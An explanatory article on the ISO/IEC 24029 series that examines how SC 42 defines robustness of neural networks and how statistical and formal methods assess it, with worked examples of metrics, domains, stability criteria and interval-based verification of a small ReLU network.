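# How ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 defines and measures the robustness of neural networks

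## The committee, its documents and the basic terms

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current image, speech and language systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series, and their joint subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, writes it. SC 42 defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". Part 1 (2021) surveys existing methods, Part 2 (2023) covers mathematical proof, and Part 3, still a draft in 2026, covers statistical measurement.

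Test standards already exist for ordinary software, such as that in cars and aircraft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Part 1 of the series, gives the reason for treating neural networks separately. They are hard to explain and, being non-linear, sometimes behave unexpectedly, so established validation methods do not always work for them. Part 1 also notes that how to characterise a network's robustness was an open research question, so clauses in the series may be less settled than they appear.

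### SC 42 and working group 3

ISO and IEC run their common work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, which has numbered subcommittees. JTC 1's history of SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) traces the subcommittee to a resolution at a plenary in Vladivostok. The management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), the boards completed its establishment in May 2018, after SC 42 had asked to include societal concerns in its work, although ISO's committee page gives 2017 as the creation date.

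The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Companies and researchers take part as experts through those bodies. Participating members work on the drafts and have one vote each, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 individual experts in SC 42. An archived ISO page from December 2020 lists 31 participating and 16 observing members.

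Working group 3, Trustworthiness, drafts SC 42's documents on the robustness of neural networks. It grew out of a study group, which delivered a report on robustness at a meeting in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018. At that meeting, SC 42 accepted the report, set up the working group and gave it three projects: bias, trustworthiness in general, and the robustness of neural networks, which became Part 1. Arnault Ioualalen of France edited Part 1 and later took on Part 2 as well. The group has since worked on ethics, functional safety and a quality model for AI systems. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the project page for Part 3 from the German standards body DIN, lists the same group as responsible for that part.

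### Reports, standards and the verbs in them

Part 1 is a technical report and Part 2 is an international standard. A technical report provides information and has no requirements, so there is nothing to comply with. An international standard can contain requirements that a company can claim to meet. Part 1 has no normative references, which are other documents whose content a user must apply. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), has two, one for AI vocabulary and one for a framework of machine-learning systems.

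In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the enquiry draft of Part 3, uses all four. Under the heading "Inception", a developer shall specify and document the robustness objectives and the metrics for them. The developer should work top-down, starting with the conditions in which the system will operate and breaking them into factors such as weather, lighting and road surface. Under "Verification and validation", a tester may divide the data into regions but shall justify the division. Under "Retirement", a final assessment is recommended. If SC 42 publishes the text as it stands, a firm can claim conformity without doing the final assessment, but not without documenting its objectives.

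Another "shall" under "Inception" requires the developer to define thresholds, the values that separate a pass from a fail, and to justify the choice in the documentation. It refers the developer to a process elsewhere in the draft for setting these values and gives no numbers itself.

Standards are voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them. On the cover of the 2022 enquiry draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC asked reviewers to keep in mind that national regulations may later cite such texts.

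### From project to publication

A standard begins as a proposal that the members vote on. If they agree, the project enters the work programme (stage 20 in ISO's numbering). Experts write working drafts and then a committee draft (stage 30), which circulates within the subcommittee. National bodies then vote on the enquiry draft, or Draft International Standard (stage 40). According to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026), both this draft and the final draft (stage 50) need approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote. Publication is stage 60. A technical report has a shorter route, with a ballot on a draft report and no enquiry.

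SC 42 approved the project for Part 1 in October 2018 and set a target date of August 2019. It then moved the target to the end of May 2020, but the report did not come out until March 2021.

SC 42 agreed in October 2019 to put the Part 2 project to a ballot. The enquiry ran from 12 July to 4 October 2022, the final draft followed in January 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard in August 2023. SC 42 prepared it with CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies, under the Vienna Agreement on technical cooperation, and this link matters for the EU AI Act.

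Part 3 entered the work programme on 22 August 2023, three weeks after Part 2 appeared. According to a Serbian record of the ISO/IEC project, the enquiry draft was registered on 2 December 2025. BSI issued it for public comment on 2 February 2026. National bodies invite comments to collect opinions at home before they vote. The Greek comment period on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 27 March, and the Finnish one on 6 April.

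The Serbian standards body also gives the latest dated stage. It lists the ISO/IEC draft at 40.60, end of the enquiry, on 28 April 2026, and ISO's own page for the ISO/IEC project has the same code. The code means that voting has closed, but it does not show how the members voted. Part 2 was published ten months after its enquiry closed. At that pace Part 3 would appear around February 2027, though this estimate rests on one precedent. Until publication the wording can change, and under the notice on the draft no one may call it an International Standard.

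### Networks, classifiers and data

A neural network is, in effect, a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. ISO/IEC defines it in Part 1 as a network of simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element applies a non-linear function to its inputs and passes the result on. For example, an element might multiply its two inputs by the weights 2 and −4, add the products, and then apply a non-linear function that replaces a negative total with zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 would give 2, while inputs of 1 and 1 would total −2 and so give 0. Without non-linear functions, the whole network would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs and could learn very little.

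A training program adjusts the network's weights on training data, such as correctly labelled photographs, until the outputs come close to the labels. Developers use validation data to choose among candidate networks, and they hold back test data to estimate how the finished network will perform on new inputs. But in the same document, "validation" on its own means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for its intended use.

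A classifier is a network that picks a label from a fixed list. The example in Part 2 is an image classifier with labels such as "car" and "airplane". It takes the brightness values of the pixels, computes a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest. A regression network returns a number instead, such as the hours a machine part will last. (Part 1 has "interpolation" for much the same task.)

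The two need different measures. For a classifier, one counts right and wrong answers, but there is more than one way to turn those counts into a score. If a test set has 95 cars and 5 airplanes, a classifier that labels everything "car" has an accuracy of 95%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each class, is 50%, because it gets every car right and every airplane wrong. Part 1 lists both measures among some twenty others, with a warning that a poorly chosen metric can mislead.

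The usual measure for a regression network is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 hours give a root mean square error of about 2.6 hours (the square root of 28/4), while the maximum error is 5 hours. The root mean square error alone is therefore not enough for an engineer who cares about the one bad prediction.

### Three families of methods

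Part 1 sorts the ways of assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical methods, and the sorting has shaped the rest of the series.

A statistical method measures performance on a specified dataset and checks the result against a threshold. Part 1 gives an example question from manufacturing, "how many defective units are produced?" For the car classifier, a tester might collect photographs taken in rain and count the correct labels. Anyone with the same network and photographs can repeat the count. To assess robustness, the tester then changes the conditions and sees how the measured value changes.

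Evaluators use formal methods to try to prove that a system always stays within its specified bounds over a whole domain, meaning a set of possible inputs. For example, an evaluator could ask whether the classifier still returns "car" for every image produced by rotating a given photograph by up to five degrees. In Part 2, ISO/IEC describes the approach in three steps: build a mathematical model of the network, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a technique that yields a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. When conditions change, the evaluator needs to know whether the new ones still lie inside the domain for which the proof holds.

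Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. A tester puts the system into a real situation, such as a field trial with a few users, judges whether it behaves satisfactorily, and then checks whether it still does in other scenarios. Statistical testing also involves observation, but SC 42 distinguishes the two by reproducibility, because an expert's verdict is partly subjective and another expert may not share it. The drafters therefore expected testers usually to combine the two approaches. Part 2 is devoted to formal methods and the draft of Part 3 to statistical methods, but none of the three parts provides a methodology for empirical testing.

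The number of possible inputs limits each approach. ISO/IEC puts the number of 8-bit colour images with n pixels at no more than $256^{3n}$. For a thumbnail of 10 by 10 pixels, that is $256^{300}$, which has 723 digits. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of these images, so testing is unlikely to give a guarantee. Proof can cover such a space, but usually with approximations, because the inputs and the network have so many dimensions. ISO/IEC therefore treats the methods in Part 1 as partial indicators of robustness, which an assessor has to combine.

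### The six-step workflow

Part 1 describes one typical workflow for all methods. For example, a firm might want to know whether its car classifier works in rain.

1. **State the robustness goals.** The firm decides what to test, by which metric and with which criterion for success. It settles on at least 95% correct labels on photographs taken in rain. Other stakeholders may have to approve the criteria.
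2. **Plan the testing.** It chooses a statistical method and 2,000 rainy photographs, and writes a testing protocol covering the rationale, design, analysis and record-keeping. The drafters point to the plan for a clinical investigation as a model.
3. **Conduct the testing**, in the real world, in simulation or both. Here the network labels the 2,000 photographs.
4. **Analyse the outcome** with the metrics from the first step. The network got 1,876 right, or 93.8%.
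5. **Interpret the results.** With 2,000 independent photographs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.7% to 94.9%, so chance in the choice of photographs is a poor excuse for the shortfall.
6. **Decide whether the test objective is achieved.** It is not, and the firm goes back to whichever earlier step needs repair.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. As an example of a goal that is too vague, the drafters give a demand that the network be robust to inputs unlike its training data. A network could meet that fully or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. The drafters' improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics. A tester still could not check a network against it, because it lacks a dataset, a choice of metric and a number like the firm's 95%.

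After the sixth step, Part 1 provides a return loop with four remedies: add goals, modify or add metrics, consider other aspects, or plan the tests again. All four change the test, and retraining the network is not listed. This is sensible where the test was incomplete or wrong. But a firm whose network missed the 95% target could also repeat the loop with a more lenient metric until the network passed, because a technical report sets no requirements ("shall" statements) that would prevent it.

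## The definition: performance maintained "under any circumstances"

Under a literal reading of SC 42's definition of robustness, no useful system is robust. Suppose someone covers the camera lens that supplies images to the car and airplane classifier. Every image is now black, so the network always returns the same label, and its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of cars and airplanes is 50%. A classifier that scored 93% with an uncovered lens has not maintained its level of performance. Further training would not help, because a black image contains no information about the object.

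Testing also cannot confirm that a network is robust in this literal sense, because a tester would have to try every circumstance, including fog, a failing memory chip and objects that nobody has photographed yet. A single failure, such as on a black photograph, is enough to show that the network is not robust.

In a note to the definition in Part 1, ISO/IEC explains that the report mainly deals with changes in the input data, but that the wording is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. ISO/IEC does address one hardware matter in the draft of Part 3. Moving a network to a different chip may require storing its weights with fewer digits, and ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods to check that the network still meets the thresholds after this change.

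### Which performance, and how much of it

SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), defines "performance" broadly as a "measurable result", which would include the electricity a network uses. The draft of Part 3 uses the word more specifically, to mean a quantitative measure of how well the system turns inputs into outputs. It equates this with "functional correctness", a term from ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems. According to arc42, a software-architecture project with a catalogue of quality terms, software engineers usually mean speed and efficiency by "performance", while AI researchers mean how well a system does its task. A speech recogniser that takes twice as long in a noisy room but gets the same words right is therefore robust in SC 42's sense.

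The tester still has to choose a metric. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, contrast a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly every video it lets through is harmless, even if it also hides many harmless ones. A shop may care more about recall, the share of shoplifters the system catches, and tolerate false alarms. Suppose the detector catches 90 of 100 shoplifters both by day and at dusk, but its false alarms rise from 30 to 210. Its recall stays at 90%, while its precision (here the share of alarms that are correct) falls from 75% to 30%. Whether the detector counts as robust to dusk therefore depends on which metric the tester specified beforehand.

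Testing whether a system "maintains" its performance also requires a numerical limit. In the statistical comparison from Part 1, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by no more than that limit when the conditions change. This can favour the less accurate network. If the limit is 5 points, and rain lowers network A's accuracy from 99% to 93% and network B's from 80% to 79%, then B passes and A fails, although A labels more photographs correctly in both kinds of weather. The definition also favours B, because B comes closer to maintaining its performance. A buyer should therefore ask how accurate a network is as well as whether it counts as robust.

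Part 3 also allows organisational measures to count towards robustness. For example, a speech recogniser for emergency calls might detect heavy noise and hand the call to a human operator. The network's transcripts would not improve, but the service as a whole might maintain its performance. The tester then measures how reliably the system detects the noise. SC 42's definition permits this because it refers to an "AI system" rather than a network, provided that the tester has stated whether the operator is part of the system.

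### From any circumstances to a domain

"Any circumstances" is even vaguer than robustness to inputs unlike the training data, a goal that Part 1 rejected. A network might handle a new distribution (how often each kind of input occurs) within its domain but fail on inputs from another domain, so a tester needs to know where the domain ends.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any property that a person or a machine can distinguish, by quantity or by kind. For example, the domain of a face-capture system might contain faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible. ISO/IEC adds that performance degrades when the camera views the face from more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below. If the developer adopts the size limit, a face 25 pixels wide lies outside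 the domain, and a failure on it does not count against the network's robustness in that domain.

A domain is bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Images of a fixed size in 8-bit colour form a bounded domain. English sentences form one only if their length is limited, because otherwise one can always add another clause. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and at most 20 words per sentence, there are fewer than $10^{94}$ possible strings, so a statement about every one of them has a definite meaning.

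Part 2 requires clearly defined attributes. For images and sound, these are usually numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel or the amplitude of a signal. For text, they can be words. Attributes also let the developer make new test cases from old ones, for example by rotating a photograph three degrees or replacing a word.

This approach is weak because it relies on someone thinking of all the relevant attributes. The drafters mention a medical scanner whose images of the same patient differ because the patient has moved slightly, the light in the room has changed, an object casts a reflection or later processing adds noise. A developer who lists position, light and noise but forgets reflections has defined a precise but incomplete domain, and a network could pass every test and still fail when a shiny bed rail causes a reflection.

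The developer also decides how wide the domain is, and a test over a narrow domain is easier to pass. Part 2 recommends, but does not require, that the domain be sufficient for the system to do its task as intended, so a buyer would do well to read the domain before the test result.

### In-domain and out-of-domain: a German speech recogniser

The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness covers special conditions that can occur inside the intended domain, such as outliers and rare events. Out-of-domain robustness, which the draft abbreviates as OOD (for out-of-distribution), covers inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft's example for both is a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany.

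| Condition | Side in the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Distant voices, a poor microphone, a corrupted file | In-domain | Can affect recordings of the intended speakers |
| Words borrowed from English | In-domain | Unusual, but now part of German |
| Austrian German | Out-of-domain | Some words and pronunciations differ |
| 80% male speakers where the domain has 50% | Out-of-domain | The data has a different distribution |

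Noise is the easiest case, but if a corrupted file has no audible speech left, there is no correct transcript for the network to produce. Borderline loanwords are harder. "Computer" is plainly a German word by now, but a manager who uses half an English sentence in a meeting in Munich may have left the domain. The drafters' test is whether the word has fully become part of the language, and a tester would need something like a named dictionary to apply it consistently.

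Austrian German is outside the domain only because the developer defined the domain that way. If the firm sold the same recogniser for German in general, a recording from Vienna would lie inside the domain, and every error on it would count against ordinary performance. The drafters want users in Vienna to know what would happen if they tried the system, without suggesting that it ought to work there. The tester can look at Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or include every form of German outside Germany, depending on what stakeholders want to know.

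The changed ratio of speakers is the strangest of the four. Say the recogniser transcribes 96% of recordings by men correctly and 90% of those by women. With equal numbers it scores 93%. With 80% men it scores 94.8%, and with 80% women 91.2%. It treats each recording exactly as before, and only the mix has changed. If $p$ is the share of men, and $m$ and $f$ are the scores for men and women, the total is

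$$pm + (1-p)f.$$

Moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore changes the total by 1.8 points, which is 0.3 times the gap between $m$ and $f$. A network is immune to such shifts only if $m$ and $f$ are equal.

So the tester could answer this question about robustness from two ordinary performance scores. The drafters separate the two kinds of assessment by their purpose, although the numbers may be identical. A developer who measures men and women separately to understand and improve the network is analysing performance, while a tester who examines the network's response to an undesirable condition is assessing robustness.

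The two documents also use "domain" slightly differently. In Part 2, a domain is a set, which has no proportions. Every man and woman in the 80/20 sample also belongs to the original set, so the sample is still in-domain by that definition. In the draft of Part 3, a different distribution is enough to make the test out-of-domain. Yet the draft's paragraph on distribution shift appears under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment". It covers data distributed differently from the *training* data, such as images that have become less clear.

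One can reconcile the two passages by distinguishing shifts towards the intended domain from shifts away from it. Suppose a firm trained the recogniser on recordings of which 90% were by men, but intends it for equal numbers of men and women. When it goes into use, the data shifts away from the training data and towards the intended domain, so this shift is in-domain. If a call centre then uses it for speakers of whom 80% are men, the data shifts away from the intended domain. The drafters do not make this distinction, and it would be worth adding before publication.

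They also classify adversarial robustness as in-domain. An adversarial example, such as a recording with a faint sound added to produce a wrong transcript, may be nearly indistinguishable from an ordinary input, so it is hard to define a domain that excludes it. But it differs from a rare event such as a bad microphone, because it occurs only if somebody makes it.

For any statistical assessment, the draft requires the organisation to document the intended domain and its attributes, whether the property is in-domain or out-of-domain, and either the atypical circumstances or the other domains it will test. If a firm describes its intended domain as "adult speakers from Germany, half of them women", that description determines the last row of the table in advance.

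### Other wordings

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, which experts prepared for working group 3, compares the definitions of robustness in ISO/IEC 22989 and Part 1. The only difference is that 22989 has "a system" where Part 1 has "an AI system". The same page also gives 22989's definitions of reliability, which is consistent intended behaviour and results, and resilience, which is the ability to recover operation quickly after an incident. A recogniser that goes down in a power cut and is back within a minute is resilient, but it did not maintain its performance during the cut.

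ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability. Its definition, as arc42 gives it, keeps "under any circumstances" but replaces "performance" with "functional correctness". According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, the drafters also had to modify the older meaning of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". That statement is compatible with the definition of robustness only if "functional correctness" can mean an imperfect level that a system maintains, such as 93%, rather than getting everything right.

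Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059 lists threats: unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, external interference, and environmental conditions. This list is more useful to a tester than the phrase "under any circumstances" because the tester can check which items apply.

ISO/IEC 25059 is being revised. ISO's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* lists a second edition in the enquiry phase, to replace the 2023 edition. According to ISS's *Software engineering* (2025), a page of the Serbian standards body, the enquiry runs from 18 December 2025 to 19 February 2026. The draft of Part 3 relies on ISO/IEC 25059 for its meaning of performance, so a change to that standard could affect Part 3.

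*Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes an older software engineering definition from a 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This fits a pocket calculator, which should show an error message rather than crash when someone divides by zero, better than it fits a neural network. A photograph of a car in heavy rain is a valid input, but a classifier may still get it wrong, and it also makes mistakes in good weather. SC 42's "level of performance" accounts for ordinary mistakes better, but the older wording at least gives testers two kinds of circumstance to start from.

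Chemists define robustness more narrowly. IUPAC's *ruggedness of a measurement procedure*, an entry in the international chemistry union's terminology, treats "robustness" as a synonym of ruggedness and defines it as the ability to "maintain acceptable performance under minor changes in operating conditions". A laboratory might only need to check a blood test at 20 and at 22 degrees. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable and what is minor, but both limits can be written down. However, the definition excludes large changes such as a snowstorm, which a self-driving car may have to handle.

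One wording is unlikely to displace the others. JTC 1's own vocabulary of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), takes definitions from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies and, for some characteristics, keeps several for use in different fields. ISO lists the document's review as closed.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Researchers have not agreed on a meaning either. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) criticizes many papers for never stating their concept of robustness, which leaves readers to infer it from the training objective or the experiments. Tamponi and colleagues collect some of the explicit definitions. One defines robustness as the insensitivity of a model's performance to errors in its parameters. Another, for text classifiers, defines it as the largest distance from a given text within which word substitutions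 leave the prediction unchanged. A third defines it as the ability to handle unforeseen shifts in real-world data. A network could do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

They propose asking two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They follow the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who treat robustness as a relation with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain that limits the changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. (This "domain" is a range of changes, whereas SC 42's is a set of inputs.) For the German recogniser, the target could be the share of words it gets right, the modifier could be background speech, the domain could be speech up to half as loud as the main speaker, and the tolerance could be two percentage points. Changing any of the four may change whether the recogniser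 counts as robust.

In this scheme, SC 42's definition has a target, performance, but no metric for it. It specifies no particular modifier or tolerance, and it sets no limit on the range of changes. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that such a general definition is too abstract to work with, and that a system robust in one context may not be robust in another.

They support this with two published studies of image networks that detect disease. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the network with six methods for making adversarial examples, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups compared performance before and after using the same score, which measures how well a network separates positive from negative cases, but the changes they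 tested were very different.

The comparison shows how much researchers' choices vary, but it is weaker evidence that the two systems needed different tests. Someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray, and tissue slides also differ between hospitals. A hospital buying either system might reasonably want both tests.

The broad wording is useful because the definition has to cover both a network that controls a turbine and one that translates letters, and no list of circumstances would suit both. One can read "any" as "whichever circumstances the tester specifies", which is in effect how the rest of the series uses it. But if someone applies the definition to a product without the rest of the series, "this system is robust" has no definite meaning, because the reader does not know the metric, the changes or the tolerance.

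### Why a stable network can fail to be robust

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes, while robustness means that the performance does. In Part 1, ISO/IEC notes that a system can have either property without the other.

The classifier that labels everything "car" is perfectly stable, since no change to the input can alter its answer, but its performance still depends on where it is used. Its accuracy is 95% on the test set with 95 cars and 5 airplanes. If it is moved to an airfield where the camera records 5 cars and 95 airplanes, its accuracy falls to 5%.

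The same classifier is robust to blur. If someone blurs the original 100 photographs, it still gets 95 right. If the tester uses balanced accuracy, the classifier scores 50% on the original set, at the airfield and with the lens covered. By that metric, a useless classifier meets the literal definition for every possible change of input, as long as both classes occur in the test.

In the opposite case, a network labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly in sunshine. In light rain, it gets the other ten right but mislabels ten that it had labelled correctly before. Its accuracy is still 90%, but it is rather unstable because its answer has changed on 20 photographs. A firm that only counts errors would notice no change, but an engineer who had written a special rule for the ten difficult photographs would have to write a new one.

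ISO/IEC nevertheless calls stability a strong indicator of robustness, because it makes the outcome more predictable. For many perturbations one can be more exact. Let $A$ be the accuracy on the original photographs, $A'$ the accuracy on the altered ones, and $d$ the share of photographs on which the network's answer changes. If the alteration leaves the correct label of each photograph as it was, then

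$$|A - A'| \le d,$$

because a photograph can go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, only if the answer changes. If rain changes 3 answers in 100, accuracy cannot fall by more than 3 points. At the airfield the inequality does not apply, because the photographs and their correct labels are new. But if an evaluator can prove that no rotation of up to five degrees changes the answer on any of the test photographs, then $d$ is zero, and no such rotation can lower the network's accuracy on them.

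## Stability and sensitivity: proving a property of a small network

Before an evaluator can prove that small changes to the input don't change a network's output, someone has to define which changes are small and what the output is. In Part 2, ISO/IEC provides a stability criterion for outputs that should stay the same, such as a label, and a sensitivity criterion for outputs that may change by a limited amount, such as the predicted number of hours a machine part will last.

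A network with two inputs is small enough to check both by hand. It computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that replaces a negative number with zero. If the margin $h_1 - h_2$ is positive, the network returns class A, and otherwise class B. The input (1, 0.6) gives $h_1 = 1.6$ and $h_2 = 0.4$, so the margin is 1.2 and the class is A. Suppose the two inputs come from sensors, and noise can move each reading by up to $e$ in either direction.

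### What each criterion must specify

For a stability criterion, ISO/IEC requires the evaluator to define the input space, the output space and the expected stability property. With $e = 0.5$, the inputs are all points with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 1.1, the possible outputs are A and B, and the expected property is that the class is A at every point in that square.

The evaluator can ask a closed question, such as whether the class is stable at $e = 0.5$, or an open one, such as how large $e$ can become before the class changes. The answer to the open question is a number that a buyer can use to compare two networks. ISO/IEC allows such comparisons only if both networks perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective for both.

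For a sensitivity criterion, the evaluator has to define the domain and the thresholds. Suppose a program uses the margin as a measure of confidence, and the margin may differ from 1.2 by at most 0.5. When each input moves by up to $e$, the margin ranges from $1.2 - 2e$ to $1.2 + 2e$, so the criterion holds up to $e = 0.25$. At $e = 0.5$ the margin ranges from 0.2 to 2.2, so the network fails the sensitivity criterion. It still meets the stability criterion because the class is A everywhere on this domain.

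Both criteria depend on knowing what the output should be. If the correct class at (0.5, 0.1) is B, a proof that the network returns A there shows that the network is wrong. ISO/IEC therefore recommends stability criteria for domains where the expected output is known to be similar throughout. It advises against them for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input can change the correct output, though an evaluator can still use them there to compare networks.

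### Three wordings of the same two terms

SC 42 has changed its account of stability and sensitivity twice since 2022.

| Document | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2, enquiry draft (2022) | Extent to which the output stays the same. Note: no response to changes that are noise | Extent to which the output varies. Note: a response to changes that are informative |
| Part 2, published (2023) | Same definition. Note: a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the changes are noise | Same definition. Note: a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the changes are informative |
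| Part 3, enquiry draft (2025) | Ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations | Ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or the variation of the model's confidence |

The published note on sensitivity contradicts the definition above it. Sensitivity is defined as the extent to which the output varies, so a more sensitive network should be more likely to change its output. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft was correct: "Sensitivity is responding to change when input change is informative." An editor probably rewrote both notes using the same wording and forgot to change "less" to "more" in the second. Someone who relied on the note would rank two networks in the wrong order.

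Two smaller changes in Part 2 also matter. The draft stated that variations in weather, pollution and lighting are typically not expected to change the network's output, which amounts to requiring stability. The published text states that they are not expected to change its *robustness*, and it is hard to see how one would test that, since robustness already concerns such variations. The draft also stated that checking stability shows whether performance "will hold too". The published text changes "will" to "can", which is more accurate because a stable network can perform badly.

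In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC no longer treats stability as a matter of degree. Under a specified perturbation, the output either stays the same or changes. This works well enough for the class of the two-input network, and degree can still be measured by the size of the perturbation. One of the draft's examples injects noise of increasing magnitude to see how long the network stays stable. But the margin changes with almost any movement of the inputs, so a regression network could hardly ever be stable in this sense, although Part 2 provides for stability criteria for regression too.

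Sensitivity has changed even more and now means an ability to stay within limits. A highly sensitive network would therefore have an output that changes little, which is the opposite of Part 2's definition and closer to its faulty note. The drafters acknowledge that their concepts only partly match those of Part 2, and attribute this to the different uses in statistical assessment. Still, a supplier who advertises "high sensitivity" could mean that the network's output changes a lot or that it changes little.

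### Local and global robustness

A local robustness property concerns the surroundings of one given input. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a distance $e$, local stability means that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le e.$$

The maximum means that each coordinate may move by up to $e$, independently of the others. For a photograph, each brightness value of each pixel is a coordinate. The drawback, as ISO/IEC points out, is that the guarantee holds around the test input and does not extend to other inputs in the dataset, so a proof for one photograph of a car does not cover another photograph.

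A global property covers all possible inputs. To define one, the evaluator states what should happen for a whole range of inputs, for example "if both readings are positive, the class is A". The two-input network has this property because, when both inputs are positive, $h_1$ is $x_1 + x_2$, while $h_2$ is either zero or $x_1 - x_2$, both of which are smaller. The evaluator cannot require the formula above to hold everywhere, because any useful classifier with continuous inputs has a border between its classes. The network returns A for (1, 0.01) and B for (1, −0.01), for example, and this is not a fault.

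Such a statement is possible because each input has a meaning. In ISO/IEC's example, collision avoidance in air traffic, an engineer can write down which values of each input are valid. Evaluators of image networks mostly prove local properties, because nobody can specify which combinations of 3,072 brightness values make up a picture of a car. They may repeat the proof for thousands of test photographs to see how often it succeeds.

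### What a solver does

The two-input network can be analysed exactly by treating each ReLU as a switch. As long as $e$ is below 0.8, $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, so $h_1$ is simply $x_1 + x_2$. That leaves two cases for $h_2$:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least $2(0.6 - e) = 1.2 - 2e$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least $1.6 - 2e$.

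The smallest margin is therefore $1.2 - 2e$, and the class is stable for every $e$ below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the point (1, 0) has a margin of zero, which counts as B. At $e = 0.7$, the point (1, −0.1) gives $h_1 = 0.9$ and $h_2 = 1.1$, so the margin is −0.2. This point is a counterexample, and running the network once confirms it.

A solver automates this reasoning by searching for a violation. The evaluator enters the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the condition that the margin is zero or less. If the solver shows that no input satisfies all three, the property holds. If it finds one that does, that input is a counterexample. The methods ISO/IEC mentions for networks built from straight-line pieces, such as this one, include satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming, where a variable that is either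 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is on. If all of a network's activations are binary, an evaluator can turn the whole network into a formula of true-or-false variables.

The proof is difficult because a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Solvers can rule out most combinations early, because many ReLUs cannot switch within a small region, but there is no guarantee that few enough will remain to check.

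### Interval propagation and abstract interpretation

A cheaper method is to push ranges through the network in place of single numbers. With $e = 0.5$, it goes as follows:

1. The inputs are $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and $x_2$ from 0.1 to 1.1.
2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.6 and 2.6, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between −0.6 and 1.4.
3. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ lies between 0.6 and 2.6, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.4.
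4. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8.

Since −0.8 is negative, the evaluator has not proved stability, although the true minimum is 0.2. The calculation combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 1.5$, and $x_1$ cannot have both values at once. In general, interval propagation guarantees a margin of only $1.2 - 4e$, so it proves stability for $e$ below 0.3.

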